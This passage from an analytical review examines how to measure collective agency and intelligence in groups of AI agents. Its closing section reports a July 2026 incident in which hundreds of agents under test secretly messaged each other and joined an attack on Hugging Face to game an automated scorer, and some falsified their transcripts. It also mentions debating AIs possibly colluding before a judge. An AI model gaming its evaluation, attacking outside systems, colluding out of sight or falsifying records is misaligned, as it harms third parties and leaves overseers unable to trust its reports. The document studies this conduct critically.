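The first two countries act much like single agents. The third seems not to, but its error is high partly because the observer doesn't know who won the draw. After the draw, the country does exactly what one citizen wants, so an observer who knew which citizen had won could predict its choice. On this account, how much agency a group has depends partly on what the observer knows, as entropy does.

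Jørgensen and colleagues complain that earlier approaches measure emergence "without providing normative criteria for when collective agency exists". The complaint applies to the measures in the previous sections, although Jørgensen and colleagues do not single them out. A positive $\Psi$, for example, does not show that the group would change its behaviour to keep reaching some outcome. This is a good reason not to infer agency from the measures, but it is not an objection to Riedl, who does not offer synergy as a test for agency.

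The causal account is also harder to apply than a dependence measure, which needs only a record. The causal test needs experiments or a reliable model of what would happen if circumstances changed. The account also describes agents that have settled into stable policies, not agents still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using it on groups of language models, for example to check that two AIs debating in front of a judge are not secretly cooperating, but have not yet done so.

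A positive result would establish only a modest kind of agency. Jørgensen and colleagues note that many philosophers require more, such as shared intentions or members who keep one another's plans in mind. List and Pettit, for instance, require a group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The actor-critic pair would not satisfy philosophers who require members to think about each other.

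### Performing better than the best member

Another approach tests what a group can achieve. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) say that a group has collective intelligence if, without a protocol designed in advance, it produces a better result than its best member working alone. They tested this on MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents, by posting tasks from accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents.

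The tasks had three levels: solving hard reasoning problems together, combining information from several comments, and simple interactions such as continuing a count. On the hard problems, the network did far worse than individual frontier models. Agents that took part in the tasks about combining information often did so correctly, but most posts received no response. Even most of the simplest tasks went unanswered. Li and colleagues conclude that a large number of agents does not by itself produce collective intelligence.

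The condition about protocols matters because a group can easily outperform its members without interacting. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, independently, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time, and we can explain this improvement without supposing that the three form an agent.

Poor performance does not rule out collective agency. A chess club that votes on every move may play worse than its strongest member and still be trying to win. Jørgensen and colleagues treat collective intelligence and collective agency as separate questions.

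A group's success can also depend mainly on rules that someone else gave it. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) gave agents a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each with one clue. The agents reported their clues to a shared table, and a program checked every report against the original card. The group found the answer 26% of the time when three agents held two cards each, and every time when four agents held four different cards each, so that the table covered every clue.

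With full coverage, groups using an 8-billion-parameter model scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model that had the same cards and number of calls but no shared table. The larger model was better at reasoning, but it did not have all the clues in one place. The advantage came from Han's rules for distributing and checking information, so it is weak evidence that the agents themselves had formed a collective.

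Another of Han's tests shows why agreement is a poor measure of success. Several reports repeated the same misleading cue. Voting, repeated sampling and free discussion did not correct the error, but checking the reports against the original records did. A group with a strong majority force could be especially prone to this kind of error. De Marzo warned in his comments to Öz that individually well-behaved agents can settle into harmful group behaviour just by conforming.

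Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that neither the members' traits nor their surroundings can fully explain what a collective does. They compare this to an old debate in psychology about whether personality or situation explains a person's behaviour. The majority force fits their view because it depends on both the model and the size of the group. GPT-4o agents that readily agree in a group of 50 would probably fail to agree in a group of 500.

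Ferrarotti and colleagues propose information theory as a common language for describing how knowledge and behaviour spread through a group. They want researchers to combine it with causal methods, theories of interaction, and a "sociology of machines" that does not assume theories of human society apply to machines. A measure of dependence is one of several tools in their programme, and it does not by itself show whether a group is an agent.

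### Human choices and human labels

The measures are supposed to avoid anthropomorphic inference by ignoring what the agents' words mean. One objection is that anthropomorphism still enters when a person chooses the variables, the macro signal and the names for the results.

Riedl's main macro signal is the group's error in reaching a target that he set. The goal was part of the design, but a high score on this signal can be mistaken for evidence that the group is pursuing one. His label "theory of mind" for one of the prompts also suggests that the agents reason about other minds, which the statistics cannot show.

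The majority-force study uses human terms throughout. Its prompt described the other agents as "all your friends". De Marzo and colleagues call their approach "AI anthropology" and compare each model's size limit with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. They acknowledge in a footnote that their language is somewhat anthropomorphic and write that they do not mean AI has a mind of its own. Öz cautions that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

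These choices are explicit, though, so other researchers can change them and see whether the result changes. For example, De Marzo and colleagues replaced "friends" with "people" in their prompt, reworded the request and tried other names for the options, and the most capable models behaved almost the same. They also found that models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". If they had given the options those names, the shared preference could have looked like agents following one another.

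Someone who reads a transcript and concludes that the agents are loyal to each other has no comparable setting to change. The reply is therefore convincing for the numbers, but it does not justify the labels researchers attach to them, because the numbers would be the same under any label. We can check a label by replacing it with a neutral one. If we call the theory-of-mind prompt "prompt C", all of Riedl's statistics still hold, but nothing in them suggests that the agents thought about one another.

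Describing groups in human terms can be reasonable when it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Han uses research on human groups, such as the finding that people tend to discuss what everyone already knows, only to decide which failures to test for, without assuming that AI agents have the same psychology. Jørgensen and colleagues defend statements like "country A wants X" as useful approximations when they help predict what the country will do.

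### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. Some found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

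METR explains the attack mainly by the agents' situation. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mostly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. One agent did much of the organizing and, while it was active, sent about 10% of the assignments that agents gave one another. METR traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with this agent.

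The psychologist Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents in the same events were a tribe, held together by shared norms, ideals and institutions, rather than a swarm, in which each member reacts to its neighbours. He cites as evidence their use of commands such as "HOLD" and "VETO", their willingness to take risks for the group, and the identity badges they created when impostors appeared. He concludes that they were "becoming conscious of themselves as a community".

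METR's evidence supports part of this. The agents assigned tasks and developed coordination rules, so they did more than copy their neighbours. But the conclusion about consciousness is anthropomorphic. Software teams also put work on hold, veto changes and check identities, so the agents could have reproduced these practices from their training text without any sense of belonging to a community.

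METR also describes the agents in human terms, for example as excited to find the message board, but its main conclusions are about what the agents wrote and did. It warns that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers have also attributed virtues to the agents. After one agent recognized the attack as malicious and declined to take part, a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* asked for the agent's name so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered".

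The agents' messages already show that they interacted, but a measure of dependence could have helped to show how much those messages mattered. As Dubnov did with his simulated walker, an analyst could measure how much the messages an agent received improve predictions of what it did next. If assignments from the organizing agent improved these predictions far more than other messages did, that would be evidence of central direction. If recent messages from any agent improved them equally, the group would look more like Morris's description of a swarm.

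The analysis would have to account for several common causes. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, writes that most of the agents ran on a single internal OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol produced roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI also launched agents in batches, and many of them stopped at the same time on 12 July. The activity levels of two agents from the same batch would therefore be correlated even if neither read the other's messages.

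Agents that used the same model and had similar tasks but never found the message board would make a useful comparison group, though they may have differed in other ways from those that did. The records are also not fully reliable, since about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some output that the agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases METR saw were small.

No measure of dependence could have shown whether the 700 agents were one agent or many agents with the same aim. The causal account suggests an experiment for a sealed simulation. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and this belief drove much of their joint work. An experimenter could correct the belief and see whether the joint work stopped. If it did, that would not settle the question on its own, because 700 separate agents that each wanted to pass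 would also stop.

A better test would look for cases where the group's interest conflicts with the member's. METR reports that some agents risked their own tasks in experiments to get information for the others, and Morris sees this as sacrifice for the good of the group. But at least some of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and Morris reports that one agent persuaded others to take part on the grounds that they had "nothing left to lose". To find out whether the agents would put the group first, an experimenter would have to offer the same choice to agents that still expected to pass.
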